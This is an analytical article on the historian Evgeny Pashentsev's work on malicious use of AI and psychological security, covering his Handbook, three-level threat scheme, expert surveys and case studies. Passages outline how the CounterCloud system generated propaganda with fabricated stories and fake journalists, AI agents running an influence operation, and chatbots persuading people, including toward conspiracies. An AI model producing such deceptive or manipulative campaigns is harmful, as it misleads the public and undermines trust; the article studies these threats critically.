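# Evgeny Pashentsev on the malicious use of AI and international psychological security

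## Pashentsev's career, research group and handbook

Evgeny Nikolaevich Pashentsev is a Russian historian who studies how people, organisations and states use artificial intelligence to manipulate minds and destabilise societies. He works at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy and at St Petersburg State University. He edited *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023) and coordinates Research MUAI, an international research group on the same subject.

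Pashentsev uses the term "malicious use of AI" (MUAI) for intentional antisocial action, open or hidden, that involves AI. The term covers releasing a deepfake (an AI-made video, image or recording that convincingly imitates a real person) to ruin a politician, but not an accidental failure of an engineer's system. Pashentsev is mainly concerned with harm to the human psyche and, through it, to politics and international relations, and he believes the danger is growing. Other researchers disagree with him about how strong the evidence for that is and who is behind the threat. His background is relevant to both disputes because he studied propaganda and Russian foreign policy before he turned to AI.

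### From Latin America to strategic communication

Pashentsev has a Doctor of Sciences degree (the higher of Russia's two research doctorates) in general history, according to his author note in *Russia in Global Affairs*. The fullest account of his career is in the contributor notes to *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024), a report on the ten countries then in the BRICS group. He coordinated the report for the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting (ICSPSC), which he directs. The notes credit him with 40 books as author or editor, more than 250 articles, and an honorary research fellowship at Birmingham University in autumn 2005.

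His job titles vary between sources. In late 2018 he was a leading researcher at the Diplomatic Academy, and by June 2019 he was also a senior researcher at St Petersburg. Modern Diplomacy's *Evgeny Pashentsev*, an undated author page, adds a professorship in the philosophy of language and communication at Moscow State University. The Diplomatic Academy of the MFA of Russia (2023) called him "Chief Researcher" when it announced the Handbook. In 2024 the ICSPSC notes again listed him as a leading researcher there, and also as a professor on St Petersburg's master's programme in AI and international security.

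AI is one of Pashentsev's later subjects. St Petersburg State University's (SPbU) publication list for 2019 to 2023 includes a book on communication between Russia and the European Union, a chapter on Russia in Latin America, work on terrorism and new technology, and a conference paper on deepfakes. ICSPSC's catalogue goes further back and includes titles on armies and politics, public relations, and psychological warfare in Hugo Chávez's Venezuela. The catalogue does not list authors, so it reflects the centre's interests more than Pashentsev's own output.

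Strategic communication connects most of this. In *The Strategic Communication of Russia in Latin America and its interpretation in the USA*, an article from about 2012, Pashentsev defines it as a state's projection of its strategic values, interests and goals into the minds of audiences at home and abroad. The state does this by aligning its "deeds, words and images" across all areas of social life, with support from professional communicators. He divides the work into public affairs (informing and influencing people and media at home), public diplomacy (direct contact with citizens and journalists abroad) and information security.

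Pashentsev uses Latin America as his test case. He argues that in the early 1990s the region got most of its news about Russia from Western media, and Russian embassies had few means of responding. But Russia's actions were a larger problem than its communication. Its trade with Cuba, an old ally, shrank thirtyfold between 1990 and 1993. Under Vladimir Putin, trade with the region rose from about $6 billion to $18 billion by 2009. Russia then expanded its media presence there, with a Cuban bureau for the news agency RIA Novosti in 2008 and Spanish-language broadcasts from the television channel Russia Today. Pashentsev concluded that the country "needs real progress, not its propagandistic imitation".

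That idea is less cynical than the word "propaganda" suggests, since it implies that a state cannot make up for bad conduct with words. Pashentsev was also advising one side, urging Russia to get better at strategic communication. He included in it the messages a state aims at "foes and enemies" in an information war.

Later versions of the definition are broader. *The Role of Culture in China's Strategic Communication* (2026), which credits Pashentsev with helping to develop the concept in Russian scholarship, quotes a 2020 wording that includes "interstate" actors such as the EU. *Strategic Communication in EU-Russia Relations, Tensions, Challenges and Opportunities* (2021), a review of his 2020 book by Tea Kvarantan Soldatić of Croatia, gives a version that also includes non-state actors.

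### The turn to AI

In April 2018 Pashentsev organised a seminar at Moscow State University on EU–Russia relations and how the media covered them. SPbU's *EU – Russia* (2018), the entry for the seminar, does not mention AI. The seminar met again a year later, and SPbU's *EU–Russia* (2019) lists Pashentsev as an invited speaker on 25 April.

By then Pashentsev had already taken up AI. His *Artificial Intelligence and Issues of National and International Psychological Security* (2018) consists of extracts from a speech he gave at a Foreign Ministry round table late that year. The ministry's press department organised the event with the state media group Rossiya Segodnya and two other bodies, and the official topic was freedom of expression online. In his speech, Pashentsev described what AI could do in psychological warfare, the organised use of information to weaken or steer an adversary's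 thinking and will.

His most developed example again came from Latin America, where EMBERS, a forecasting system funded by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, used public data to predict civil unrest. Pashentsev saw two ways to abuse such a tool. The "light" way is to publicise a forecast so that people believe an event is inevitable. The "heavy" way is to use the forecast for planning. If the program predicted a protest of about 10,000 people, with several deaths, that would not bring down the government, a hostile group could set out a month beforehand to raise the number of victims and have more prominent people among them. It could then run the program again to see whether the predicted outcome had changed, and adjust. Pashentsev offered no case of anyone doing this, but argued that nobody could rule it out.

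He also told the round table that nobody in Russia had done research of this kind, and that work abroad was only fragmentary. That claim is too broad, since his own 2024 report for ICSPSC cites 2018 work by Miles Brundage and colleagues among the first attempts to classify malicious uses of AI. Treating the psychological side as a subject in its own right was fairly new.

There was money in prospect too. St Petersburg University was already backing one long-term project, the team had applied for seven more grants, and Pashentsev hoped for about 60 million roubles by 2021. The plan was for software as much as scholarship. Averkin, Bazarkina and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Psychological Security*, a paper Pashentsev co-wrote, describe a decision-support system with three parts:

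- A fuzzy cognitive map, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a weight on each link, would produce forecasts and scenarios.
- A method of hierarchies, which breaks a decision into levels and ranks the options, would assess the situation and the possible threats.
- Neural networks would read texts from the internet and social media and keep the other two parts up to date.

No chapter title in the Handbook four years later refers to such a system. The work that followed was mostly political analysis.

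The new subject's founding text dates from June 2019. That month, members of the European–Russian Communication Management Network, which Pashentsev coordinated, spoke on a panel about malicious AI at a UNESCO-linked conference in the Siberian city of Khanty-Mansiysk. Days later, on 14 June, a seminar on the same theme at the Diplomatic Academy adopted a final document on the network's initiative. The EU–Russia meetings had contributed to the AI work by giving Pashentsev a circle of foreign colleagues. The Latin American news agency ALAI published the document as *International psychological security* (2019). Its signatories wanted a mechanism under United Nations guidance to stop some states from dominating others through AI, a more even distribution of AI research, and a working group to continue the programme. They wrote that AI could turn against people through "our bad will" and the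 bad sides of the current social order, and did not blame the technology itself.

### What "psychological security" means

The phrase has roots in the work of the American psychologist Abraham Maslow and in Russian scholarship. Maslow held that once people have met their basic bodily needs, the need for security becomes prominent, meaning protection, stability, good health and confidence about the future. Among Russian writers, Pashentsev cites Roshchin and Sosnin (1995) and Grachev (1998) as users of the notion. At the national level he follows Barishpolets, who defines psychological security as the protection of citizens, groups and a country's whole population from negative psychological influence.

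In the ICSPSC report, Pashentsev defines international psychological security as the protection of the system of international relations from negative psychological influences. This includes defence against deliberate efforts, by states or anyone else, to destabilise that system for competitive advantage. The destabilisation can be partial or complete, local or global, brief or lasting, hidden or open.

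The meaning of psychological security changes as the concept is extended from individuals to populations and then to international relations. Maslow meant something a person needs and feels. Barishpolets meant shielding a population from outside influence, which is a task for a state. A system of international relations has no psyche, so Pashentsev's version depends on the minds of leaders and publics, and nearly any hostile message with diplomatic consequences could count as a breach. His definition is useful for drawing attention to a class of harm, but it would be hard to measure anything with it.

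It also fits Russian policy language. Russia's Doctrine of Information Security, which Putin approved in 2000 and which Pashentsev quotes in the Latin America article, defines information security as the protected condition of national interests in the information domain. Its list of external threats includes foreign states that develop concepts of information war. The title of the Russian edition, ICSPSC's *Злонамеренное использование ИИ и вызовы информационно-психологической безопасности в странах БРИКС* (2024), makes the similarity clearer because it uses the term "information-psychological security".

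The word "antisocial" is a weak point in the definition of malicious use. Pashentsev applies it to actors ranging from individual criminals to corrupt state institutions and "powerful egoistic interest groups". Yet the signatories of the 2019 document, in the text ALAI published, accepted that systems of psychological warfare can serve "social and protective purposes" as well as selfish ones. Two governments could therefore run the same AI-driven campaign and only one of them would be using AI maliciously, depending on their purposes. The document contains no test for judging those purposes.

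### Research MUAI and its publisher

The working group that the seminar called for seems to have become Research MUAI, which ICSPSC says was founded the same year. As its full name indicates, the group studies threats to international psychological security in particular. Pashentsev describes it as a collaboration of researchers from seven countries, with joint publications, conferences and seminars. ALAI's *Challenges for international psychological security with use of artificial intelligence* reports that in November 2020 members from Russia, Romania and France spoke on a panel at St Petersburg University before about 40 participants.

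The group has published dozens of articles, the Handbook and the BRICS report, and has run two rounds of expert surveys. From 2021 to 2023, Pashentsev also led the Russian side of a project with the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences on the malicious use of AI in Northeast Asia. Pashentsev, Blekanov and colleagues (2024) continued this line of research in *Malicious use of artificial intelligence and challenges to psychological security in China*.

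His closest collaborator is Darya Bazarkina, a specialist in terrorism and communication at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Europe. Their group of collaborators looks narrower in the recent work. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security* credits the BRICS report to ten researchers from three countries. The contributor notes identify four of the ten as members of Research MUAI. Another four were master's students at the time, three at St Petersburg and one at the Diplomatic Academy.

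ICSPSC, which publishes the group's reports from Moscow, is much older than the group. Researchers and consultants from several countries founded it in March 2002, and it has since published more than 30 books and reports in Russian, English and Spanish. By its own count, over 109 researchers from 29 countries have written for it. Pashentsev directs the centre, coordinates the research group and edits the reports, so he is in effect their publisher as well. The Handbook, however, was published by Palgrave Macmillan, an international academic press.

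### The 2023 Handbook

The book appeared in June 2023 and runs to about 700 pages. The Diplomatic Academy of the MFA of Russia presented it as the first comprehensive study of its subject, written by 23 researchers from 11 countries, including India, China, Russia and the United States. Pashentsev wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 25 chapters. Bazarkina wrote another alone, so one or both of them worked on almost half the chapters.

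The Handbook has four parts, between an introduction and a conclusion by Pashentsev. Part I covers forms and methods, such as deepfakes, hate speech, online radicalisation and agenda-setting (influencing which issues people think about). Part II covers areas of use, including the Covid-19 pandemic, election campaigns, terrorism and corporate reputation. Part III is the longest, with ten chapters on countries and regions. China, India, Japan and Germany each have their own chapter. No chapter covers Russia alone, but Sergei Samoilenko and Inna Suvorova compare American and Russian experience of deepfakes and strategic deception. Part IV covers future developments, namely the metaverse and much stronger AI.

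Several contributors had spoken on their themes in Khanty-Mansiysk four years earlier, and ALAI's *Academic events in Russia* (2019) summarises the talks. Bazarkina, who wrote the chapter on terrorists, distinguished the use of AI to kill people and destroy things from its use in propaganda. She argued that terrorists would take up AI once it reached ordinary consumers, because they had already taken up social media, encryption and drones. Her forecast from their past habits was reasonable, but it was not yet evidence of AI-driven terrorist propaganda.

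Pierre-Emmanuel Thomann, who runs the Brussels association Eurocontinent, wrote the chapter on the EU. States compete to control land, sea, air and cyberspace, and he expected AI to add what he called "space-time" dominance. He worried that countries without their own data and technology would come to depend on other states or on private companies, because AI research needs large stores of data. This stretches the Handbook's subject considerably, since a country can become dependent in that way without anyone using AI maliciously.

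Aleksandr Raikov, of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Control Sciences, expected an "Artificial Super-Intellect" to arrive sooner or later and warned of traps on the way that could irreparably damage society. He attributed the danger to stereotyped research habits, the involvement of too few disciplines and too little international collaboration. His proposed remedies included reconciling quantum mechanics with relativity. His chapter in the Handbook is about unpredictable threats from the malicious use of strong AI.

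Of everything in the book, Pashentsev has since relied most on the second chapter, which he wrote about how to classify the threats. The three-level scheme in the ICSPSC report comes from that chapter.

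## Three levels of threat, from false images of AI to AI-driven propaganda

Pashentsev sorts malicious uses of AI by how directly they attack people's minds. His introduction to the 2024 report by ICSPSC describes three levels.

Level one consists of deliberately distorted accounts of AI that benefit antisocial groups. AI itself plays no direct part in the harm. Some accounts exaggerate the dangers, claiming that robots will soon force everyone out of work and AI will enslave those who remain. Pashentsev thinks such stories can hold back useful technology and cause social conflict. Other accounts overstate AI's benefits, which can lead investors, companies and governments into bad decisions and end in a market crash.

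Level two covers harmful uses of AI whose main aim is not psychological. These include drone attacks, cyberattacks on vulnerable infrastructure, hidden interference with an organisation's decisions, and much ordinary crime. One of Pashentsev's examples is FraudGPT, a chatbot that criminals could rent from $200 a month to write phishing emails.

At the third level, attackers use AI mainly to cause psychological harm. This level covers psychological warfare and perception management, which is a planned and often hidden campaign to shape how an audience sees events. For example, a government might use bots and deepfakes to ruin a foreign politician's reputation.

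The same technology can appear at every level. A malicious actor could spread fear of a "robot uprising" (level one), hack robots (level two) or use them to give people false information (level three). Pashentsev considers a deepfake that tricks one employee into sending money to be on the border between levels two and three, while a deepfake that targets a mass audience is clearly level three.

His main example of a threat moving between levels is a terrorist drone attack. The attack is level two, even though it causes panic and shock. If the attackers also use AI to help run a broad information campaign, the threat reaches level three. *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Pashentsev, 2021) calls this mixture a "combined attack".

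The example shows a problem with separating levels two and three by their main aim, as Pashentsev does. Terrorists usually attack to frighten people who are not at the scene, so by that test a terrorist drone strike is already level three, with or without a campaign. In practice he seems to ask whether the attackers use AI to communicate, which is easier to observe than their purpose.

### Why the third level ranks highest

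Pashentsev accepts that the first two levels could be catastrophic, and could even lead to a third world war. He ranks level three above them because, he argues, AI could at some stage of development let antisocial groups influence or even control public consciousness. Those groups could then destabilise a country or the whole international system without warning. Anyone with reliable psychological control over an enemy would need the other two levels only as support.

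The ranking therefore depends on a power that nobody has yet shown. It tells us little about which level does the most damage today.

As a historical parallel, Pashentsev also writes that manipulation of public consciousness "ensured Hitler's victory" in the 1933 Reichstag elections. But Hitler was already chancellor by the March vote, his followers were beating and jailing opponents, and his party still won only about 44%. Pashentsev explains how fascism worked better in his 2021 report, where he lists skilful propaganda alongside a shortage of information, bans on alternative channels and open violence.

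Researchers usually study deepfakes, bots and predictive tools one at a time, and Pashentsev believes they miss what the tools can do together. A hostile group could combine the unrest forecasts he described in 2018 with deepfakes to supply the provocation and bots to spread it. Each of these might look minor if studied alone. Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019) had already listed deepfakes, manipulative agenda-setting and "prognostic weapons" together in *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security*.

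More general AI systems would make such combinations cheaper. Pashentsev gives the example of Gato, a 2022 system from Google's DeepMind that could chat, play video games and move a robot arm. He wrongly says that it could outperform human experts on 450 tasks. DeepMind reported that Gato reached at least half the expert score on about 450 of 604 tasks. Pashentsev's argument about cost doesn't depend on this figure, but he gives no measurement showing that a combined campaign has more effect than its parts would have separately.

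### What AI adds to psychological operations

Pashentsev has twice listed the advantages AI gives to people who run offensive or defensive psychological operations. The first list comes from a 2021 conference paper on agenda-setting, which he quotes in that year's expert report. The second is in his 2024 article for the Russian International Affairs Council.

| Advantage | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
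| Volume of information | Achieved | Achieved |
| Speed of production and spread | Achieved | Achieved |
| Obtaining and processing data | In development | Achieved |
| Predictive analytics | In development | Achieved |
| Support for decision-making | In development | Achieved |
| New ways to educate people | Not listed | Achieved |
| Methods of persuasion | In development | Not listed |
| Credibility of the information | In development | Not yet |
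| Intellectual and emotional force | In development | Not yet |
| A higher level of thinking through general and strong AI | Not listed | May need scientific breakthroughs |

(In Pashentsev's usage, general AI matches human abilities, while strong AI also has desires, intentions and a will.)

The score rises from two out of eight to six out of nine, but the lists differ. On the seven items they share, the count rises from two to five. Pashentsev called the 2021 assessment "qualitative and rather approximate", and neither list has a threshold for "achieved". The scores are best read as one informed observer's impression of a fast-moving field.

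Credibility and force, the two items still missing in 2024, matter most for the third level. Producing unlimited text does little for a propagandist if nobody believes it. Pashentsev expected existing technology to deliver both in the foreseeable future. To suggest how, he cites an experiment in which drug researchers told their AI model to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, and it produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours. He suspects that someone could use AI in the same way to find means of causing psychological harm.

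Researchers have since tried something similar with persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and compared their views with those of a control group. In some versions, a second model scored possible replies for persuasiveness, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. Training of this general kind raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. With the most persuasive settings combined, opinions moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

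Voting intentions are harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

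Chatbots can also increase people's belief in falsehoods. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had about 2,700 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory when told to argue for it about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it.

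On this evidence, Pashentsev's "not yet" for credibility is out of date, at least for conversations. The evidence does not show the same for emotional force, because in both 2025 studies the chatbots persuaded mainly by offering many factual claims. Hackenburg's team also found that techniques such as moral reframing did worse than a simple instruction to persuade. The settings that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Pashentsev treats "intellectual and emotional" force as a single item, so his list does not allow for one arriving without the other.

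The results also count against his 2024 forecast that chatbots and avatars would allow "highly personalized and effective types of manipulation". Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point in Hackenburg's experiments. All these participants had also agreed to talk, whereas a real campaign first has to get people's attention.

### Agenda-setting and deepfakes

Agenda-setting does not require changing anyone's mind. Someone can affect an election just by filling the news with immigration or corruption for a month. Pashentsev's 2021 paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence through Agenda Setting*, treats this as a danger to political stability. Volume and speed, the two advantages he considered already achieved, are also the most useful for agenda-setting.

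Every item in an agenda-setting campaign can be true, so including these campaigns is a good addition to a field that concentrates on fakes. But newspapers, ministries and charities also try to set the agenda, and it is hard to say when doing so becomes malicious. Pashentsev's answer in the 2024 report is mostly political. He argues that in the United States, military and political interests have turned agenda-setting into a tool of psychological warfare, and he sees similar processes elsewhere.

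Platforms also affect what people see by removing content. Pashentsev cites 2019 figures in which Facebook took down 7,960 items in Pakistan and 2,182 in Germany after outside requests, but no more than six in any African country. He concludes that small and poor countries are more exposed. The figures fit that view, though they could also reflect fewer requests from African governments.

Pashentsev's work on deepfakes is more moderate than his other work. In *Malicious use of deepfakes and political stability*, Pashentsev (2020) argues that deepfakes are a growing threat to democracy because they are cheap, varied, easy to spread and getting better. But he opposes a complete ban because they have uses in education and health care, and police could use them to set up false targets for criminals.

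Cheaper and better fakes make harm easier to do, but they don't show that harm is increasing. The 2020 American presidential election was a useful test. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, notes that the malicious political deepfakes many people had feared did not affect it. He thinks the warnings about deepfakes helped prevent such an effect, though this is hard to prove without a comparable election in which there were no warnings. If he is right, alarm about AI can protect the public, and level one does not account for that possibility.

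*Deepfakes Primer and Forecast*, from NATO StratCom COE, the alliance's research centre on strategic communication, also concludes that the threat is real but narrower than people often suggest. It further warns that deepfakes distract from the deeper causes of disinformation, a concern close to Pashentsev's view that technology is most dangerous in a "sick society".

Several cases in his 2024 report are weaker than they look. In Gabon, people mistook a genuine video of President Ali Bongo for a deepfake, and Pashentsev gives this as the reason for the failed coup of January 2019. He discusses the case under level three, but nobody had used AI. If anything, it is nearer to level one, because a false belief about AI caused the harm. A better example is an apparently AI-made image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter in May 2023 and caused a brief dip in the stock market.

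### The South Korean avatar

During South Korea's 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk-yeol's team made an AI avatar of him. It looked like the candidate but used salty language and internet jokes to appeal to younger voters. Seven million people visited a website where they could ask it questions. Some critics objected when the avatar used humour to deflect attention from Yoon's past scandals.

Pashentsev wrote in his article on the case that Yoon's avatar "helped him win the election", and by 2024 he was crediting the technology with a significant impact on the result. His source for the first claim is a company, Vastmindz. The figures he takes from the news agency AFP measure attention rather than votes. Yoon won by less than one percentage point, so almost anything might have made the difference, and nobody can credit the avatar in particular.

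It is also unclear why this counts as malicious use, since the candidate's own team made the avatar and its creators promoted it as the first official deepfake candidate. Pashentsev worries that an avatar can make voters see qualities the real politician lacks, and that human rivals will struggle to compete with an avatar that never needs rest. He asks whether "deepfake presidents" will replace "televised presidents". That is a reasonable worry about campaigning, but speechwriters and advertising agencies have long made candidates look better than they are.

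### CounterCloud

Pashentsev's clearest example of cheap propaganda is CounterCloud, an automated disinformation system that an anonymous developer built in 2023. According to Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023), it took about two months to build and cost less than $400 a month to run.

The developer, who used the name Nea Paw, explained in a video how the system worked. It collected articles from a list of news feeds, and one module selected which ones to answer. A language model then wrote a counter-article, sometimes with invented stories or historical events, and varied the tone and structure to make the articles harder to spot. The system added a fake journalist with a photograph and biography, and sometimes an audio clip or fake reader comments. It wrote replies for Twitter in the same way. In one test it ran for three days without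 human help.

Pashentsev gets the cost, the time and the degree of automation right, and he reports that the developer never released the system. But he describes its output only as "anti-Russian", although the system could have been used for any side. The developer chose Russia against the United States as a test case, partly because Russian state media publish so much material to answer. The developer set the system against Trump and in favour of Joe Biden as well, so that it would also produce arguments against Western journalists.

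Pashentsev repeats the developer's own estimate that CounterCloud's content was convincing 90% of the time. The articles stayed behind a password and the tweets were never posted, so the content had no public audience. The project showed that one or two people could produce propaganda cheaply, but not whether the propaganda would work.

Others have since gone further. Olejnik, in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, describes AI agents that planned a campaign, published material, measured its progress and adjusted their approach. This is close to the combined operation Pashentsev has in mind, but it ran on a simulated social platform. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a public site that published 94 articles through an automated system. The system also sent bots to ask real people for quotes,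 and a detection tool classified 69% of the articles as entirely machine-written.

Propagandists still have difficulty reaching an audience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes operators who built a convincing-looking institute with supposed expert affiliates, yet most of their posts got few views.

### When a warning counts as an attack

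Whether an act is "antisocial" depends on its purpose, and this is most troublesome at level one. A drone strike or a fake video leaves evidence, but a warning about AI is an attack only if the speaker deliberately distorts the facts for an antisocial purpose. Outsiders cannot see the motive, so they are likely to judge by whether the warning sounds exaggerated. They could then class a sincere researcher who holds an unpopular view with propagandists.

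Pashentsev's own writing shows how easily this could happen. In his 2021 expert report he complained of "major yet completely unfounded concerns about AI" and feared they might produce a movement of new Luddites. Perhaps he meant only some concerns, but he did not say which. A few pages later he warned that malicious AI could contribute to "techno-fascism", followed by the "almost conflict-free liquidation of the population" as machines replaced people. A reader who did not know the author could easily take that warning for a level-one scare story.

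By 2024 he himself was writing of "existential risks facing humanity", and he welcomed a meeting in Beijing at which Western and Chinese scientists warned of possible catastrophe within our lifetimes. He may have changed his mind, or he may always have distinguished serious dangers from silly ones. Either way, "completely unfounded" is now harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of human control over AI as a risk whose likelihood specialists dispute. That disagreement is a poor basis for calling one side's fears a distortion.

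Pashentsev has a good reply. His definition requires deliberate distortion, so it excludes honest mistakes, and it applies to hype as much as to fear. To address unfounded fears, he recommended that scientists explain AI better to the public, which does not involve silencing anyone. He could also judge speakers by their conduct rather than their motives, by asking whether they hide who they are or who pays them.

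A recent case suggests how that would work. Ground News' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent* relays OpenAI's finding that Chinese operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to make cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans hold that view sincerely, and it may be true in some places. The operators' false identities are what make the campaign malicious, whether or not the bills really went up. (Because they used AI to make the cartoons, Pashentsev would probably call it a combined attack.)

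A test based on whether speakers conceal their identity would clear researchers who sign their warnings, but also company executives who exaggerate AI's benefits under their own names. Pashentsev considers such hype no less dangerous than the scare stories.

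## What the expert surveys, the BRICS report and the forecasts show

Pashentsev's three levels describe what people could do with AI, not how often they do it. For evidence that the danger is growing, he relies mainly on two surveys of experts, his group's report on the BRICS countries and his own forecasts. He also gives figures for one trend, reporting in the introduction to his 2021 survey that there was evidence of organised social media manipulation in 28 countries in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019. These figures include manipulation done without AI, and some of the rise may be due to researchers looking harder.

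### Two surveys and a collection of essays

ICSPSC published reports titled *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The 2020 report is a 26-page collection of essays that Pashentsev coordinated, not a survey. It includes Aleksandr Raikov's two-page essay, *AI Threat Escalates* (2020). *The malicious use of artificial intelligence* (2020), a Daily Asian Age column from the same month, summarises six of the group's essays, including Raikov's.

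In his own essay, Pashentsev argued that the coronavirus pandemic would increase threats to psychological security, because internet use was high, protection was weak, and societies were divided and often corrupt. Kaleria Kramar of ICSPSC thought the threat in Mexico was real but expected most Mexicans not to see it as urgent. Both offered arguments rather than measurements, but the 2021 questionnaire directed respondents to the collection, described as "a similar publication", so they could read Pashentsev's views before giving their own.

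Pashentsev ran the first survey between June and October 2021, sending 13 questions to 58 specialists in 14 countries. Nineteen people from ten countries answered. Seven were from Russia and three from Vietnam, the two countries that funded the project. Two were from the United Kingdom, and one each from Belarus, Belgium, Cuba, France, Poland, Romania and the United States. He had looked mainly for political scientists and specialists in security and law, and only four respondents had a technical background in AI.

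Four questions asked how much malicious use of AI raises the threat to international psychological security, in the world and in Northeast Asia:

| | Strongly | Noticeably | Only slightly | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2021 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| World, by 2030 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Northeast Asia, 2021 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Northeast Asia, by 2030 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

No respondent chose "not at all". Pashentsev concludes that the experts expected things to get worse, which is a fair reading of the first two rows. But the questionnaire did not define "strongly" or "noticeably", and it had no option for people who did not know. The question about how much AI misuse "will increase" the threat by 2030 is also ambiguous, because respondents could have taken it to mean an increase since 2021 or the total effect of AI misuse in 2030.

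The regional answers do not fit Pashentsev's expectations very well. He chose Northeast Asia because he believed that advanced AI and bitter disputes between states made it especially vulnerable, yet fewer respondents chose "strongly" for the region than for the world. None of the respondents worked in China, Japan or Korea. Pashentsev had not focused on recruiting from the region because he planned a separate survey there.

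His summary also makes one answer sound more certain than it was. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, the two British respondents, filled in one questionnaire together. They began their answer about Northeast Asia in 2030 with "We do not know", then said it depended on what governments did after their trials of emotion-reading AI. Pashentsev quotes the explanation but leaves out the first sentence.

### What the experts were worried about

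Two people who both ticked "noticeably" may have been rating quite different things, because the experts raised different concerns in their written answers. Bakir and McStay were worried about AI that reads people's emotions from their faces, voices and posts. Marina Reshetnikova of Russia wrote about governments that spy on their citizens, and Nguyen Quoc Hung of Vietnam about crime and terrorism. Pierre-Emmanuel Thomann thought the main danger was that someone would use AI "to impose a unipolar world".

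The ranking of countries has the same problem, because it mixes likely victims with likely culprits. Six respondents put China first in Northeast Asia for the level of threat. Some had in mind what the Chinese government does to its own people, while Raikov chose China, Japan and South Korea because they compete with the United States. Matthew Crosston, the only American, avoided this problem by listing China and North Korea as domestic threats, and Japan and South Korea as international ones.

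Crosston was the clearest dissenter. When asked which threats mattered most, he said he did not entirely agree with the question. He thought malicious AI exploits people's failure to judge information and context, and he wanted better education rather than treating AI misuse as a threat comparable to "kinetic weapons". He called international cooperation "almost irrelevant" because the misuse happens far below the level where laws and sanctions work. If he is right, the UN mechanism that Pashentsev's network proposed in 2019 would achieve little.

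Most of the others thought cooperation was important but difficult. Robert Borkowski of Poland suggested a regular global report, perhaps under the UN. He also noted that some states use AI maliciously themselves, which is a good reason to expect resistance. Thomann had more hope for ad hoc coalitions than for large organisations.

Bakir and McStay accepted that researchers had documented attempts to sway voters through social media in Brazil, Nigeria, Spain, the UK and the United States. But they wrote that an effect on election results was "not yet proven" and might never be, because it is so hard to work out why people vote as they do. They added that the attempts could do harm even if they failed, because people who know about them may stop trusting elections. This is a better argument for concern than Pashentsev's claim about Yoon's avatar, because it does not depend on a campaign having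 changed the result.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

Pashentsev discloses that he had already worked with 21 of the 58 people he invited and seven of the 19 who replied. A third of the people he had worked with replied, as did about a third of the others (12 of 37), so knowing him seems to have made no difference to who answered. It may have affected what they said, but he does not report the two groups' answers separately.

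Several respondents also appear elsewhere in the group's work. Raikov and the Cuban respondent, Raynel Batista Tellez, had both written essays for the 2020 collection. Vitali Romanovski, who answered for Belarus, had been Pashentsev's student. *Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence for Terrorist Purposes* (2021), his conference paper from the same year as the survey, lists Pashentsev as academic supervisor and cites the 2020 collection. Romanovski and another respondent, Sergey Sebekin, later wrote chapters of the BRICS report. Their answers may have been sincere, but agreement within such a circle is weaker evidence than agreement among 19 strangers.

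Pashentsev also conceded that most of the world's regions had no respondents, that the field was still forming, and that 13 questions could not cover it. He acknowledged that the experts differed in how much time they had and how well they knew each topic, and he recommended combining surveys with other methods. In his summary for the Russian International Affairs Council, he attributed the spread of answers partly to a "limited statistical base". Svetlana Gorokhova, one of the Russian respondents, went further and wrote that there was "not enough empirical data to objectively assess possible future harm".

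Much larger consultations are possible. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, credits more than 200 experts from universities, industry, governments and international bodies in a report on responsible innovation in AI. Pashentsev's survey is decent evidence that a small group of specialists, many of them close to his project, were worried in 2021, but it is very little evidence of how far the threat had grown.

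The second survey had 25 respondents from 12 countries. The Diplomatic Academy of the MFA of Russia (2023) publicised Pashentsev's review of it in January 2023. He writes that the new results allow a comparison with 2021, but he gives no answer counts and identifies no change in the experts' views. Without those counts, the survey adds no evidence that the threat is growing.

Pashentsev argues from recent events. His examples from the war in Ukraine include facial recognition by the American company Clearview AI, which draws on 20 billion images, and a program by Primer, also American, that transcribes and translates Russian soldiers' conversations. He presents them as tests of AI in conflict, "including psychological warfare", though both are mainly tools for gathering intelligence. He is more careful about deepfakes that trick companies into sending money. These were not yet common, he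 wrote, so the risk was "fairly minor—for now".

### The report on ten BRICS countries

The International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting published its 120-page BRICS report in April 2024. A separate chapter applies the three levels of threat to each of the ten countries. In the introduction, Pashentsev draws on published polls, other people's research and news stories rather than a new survey.

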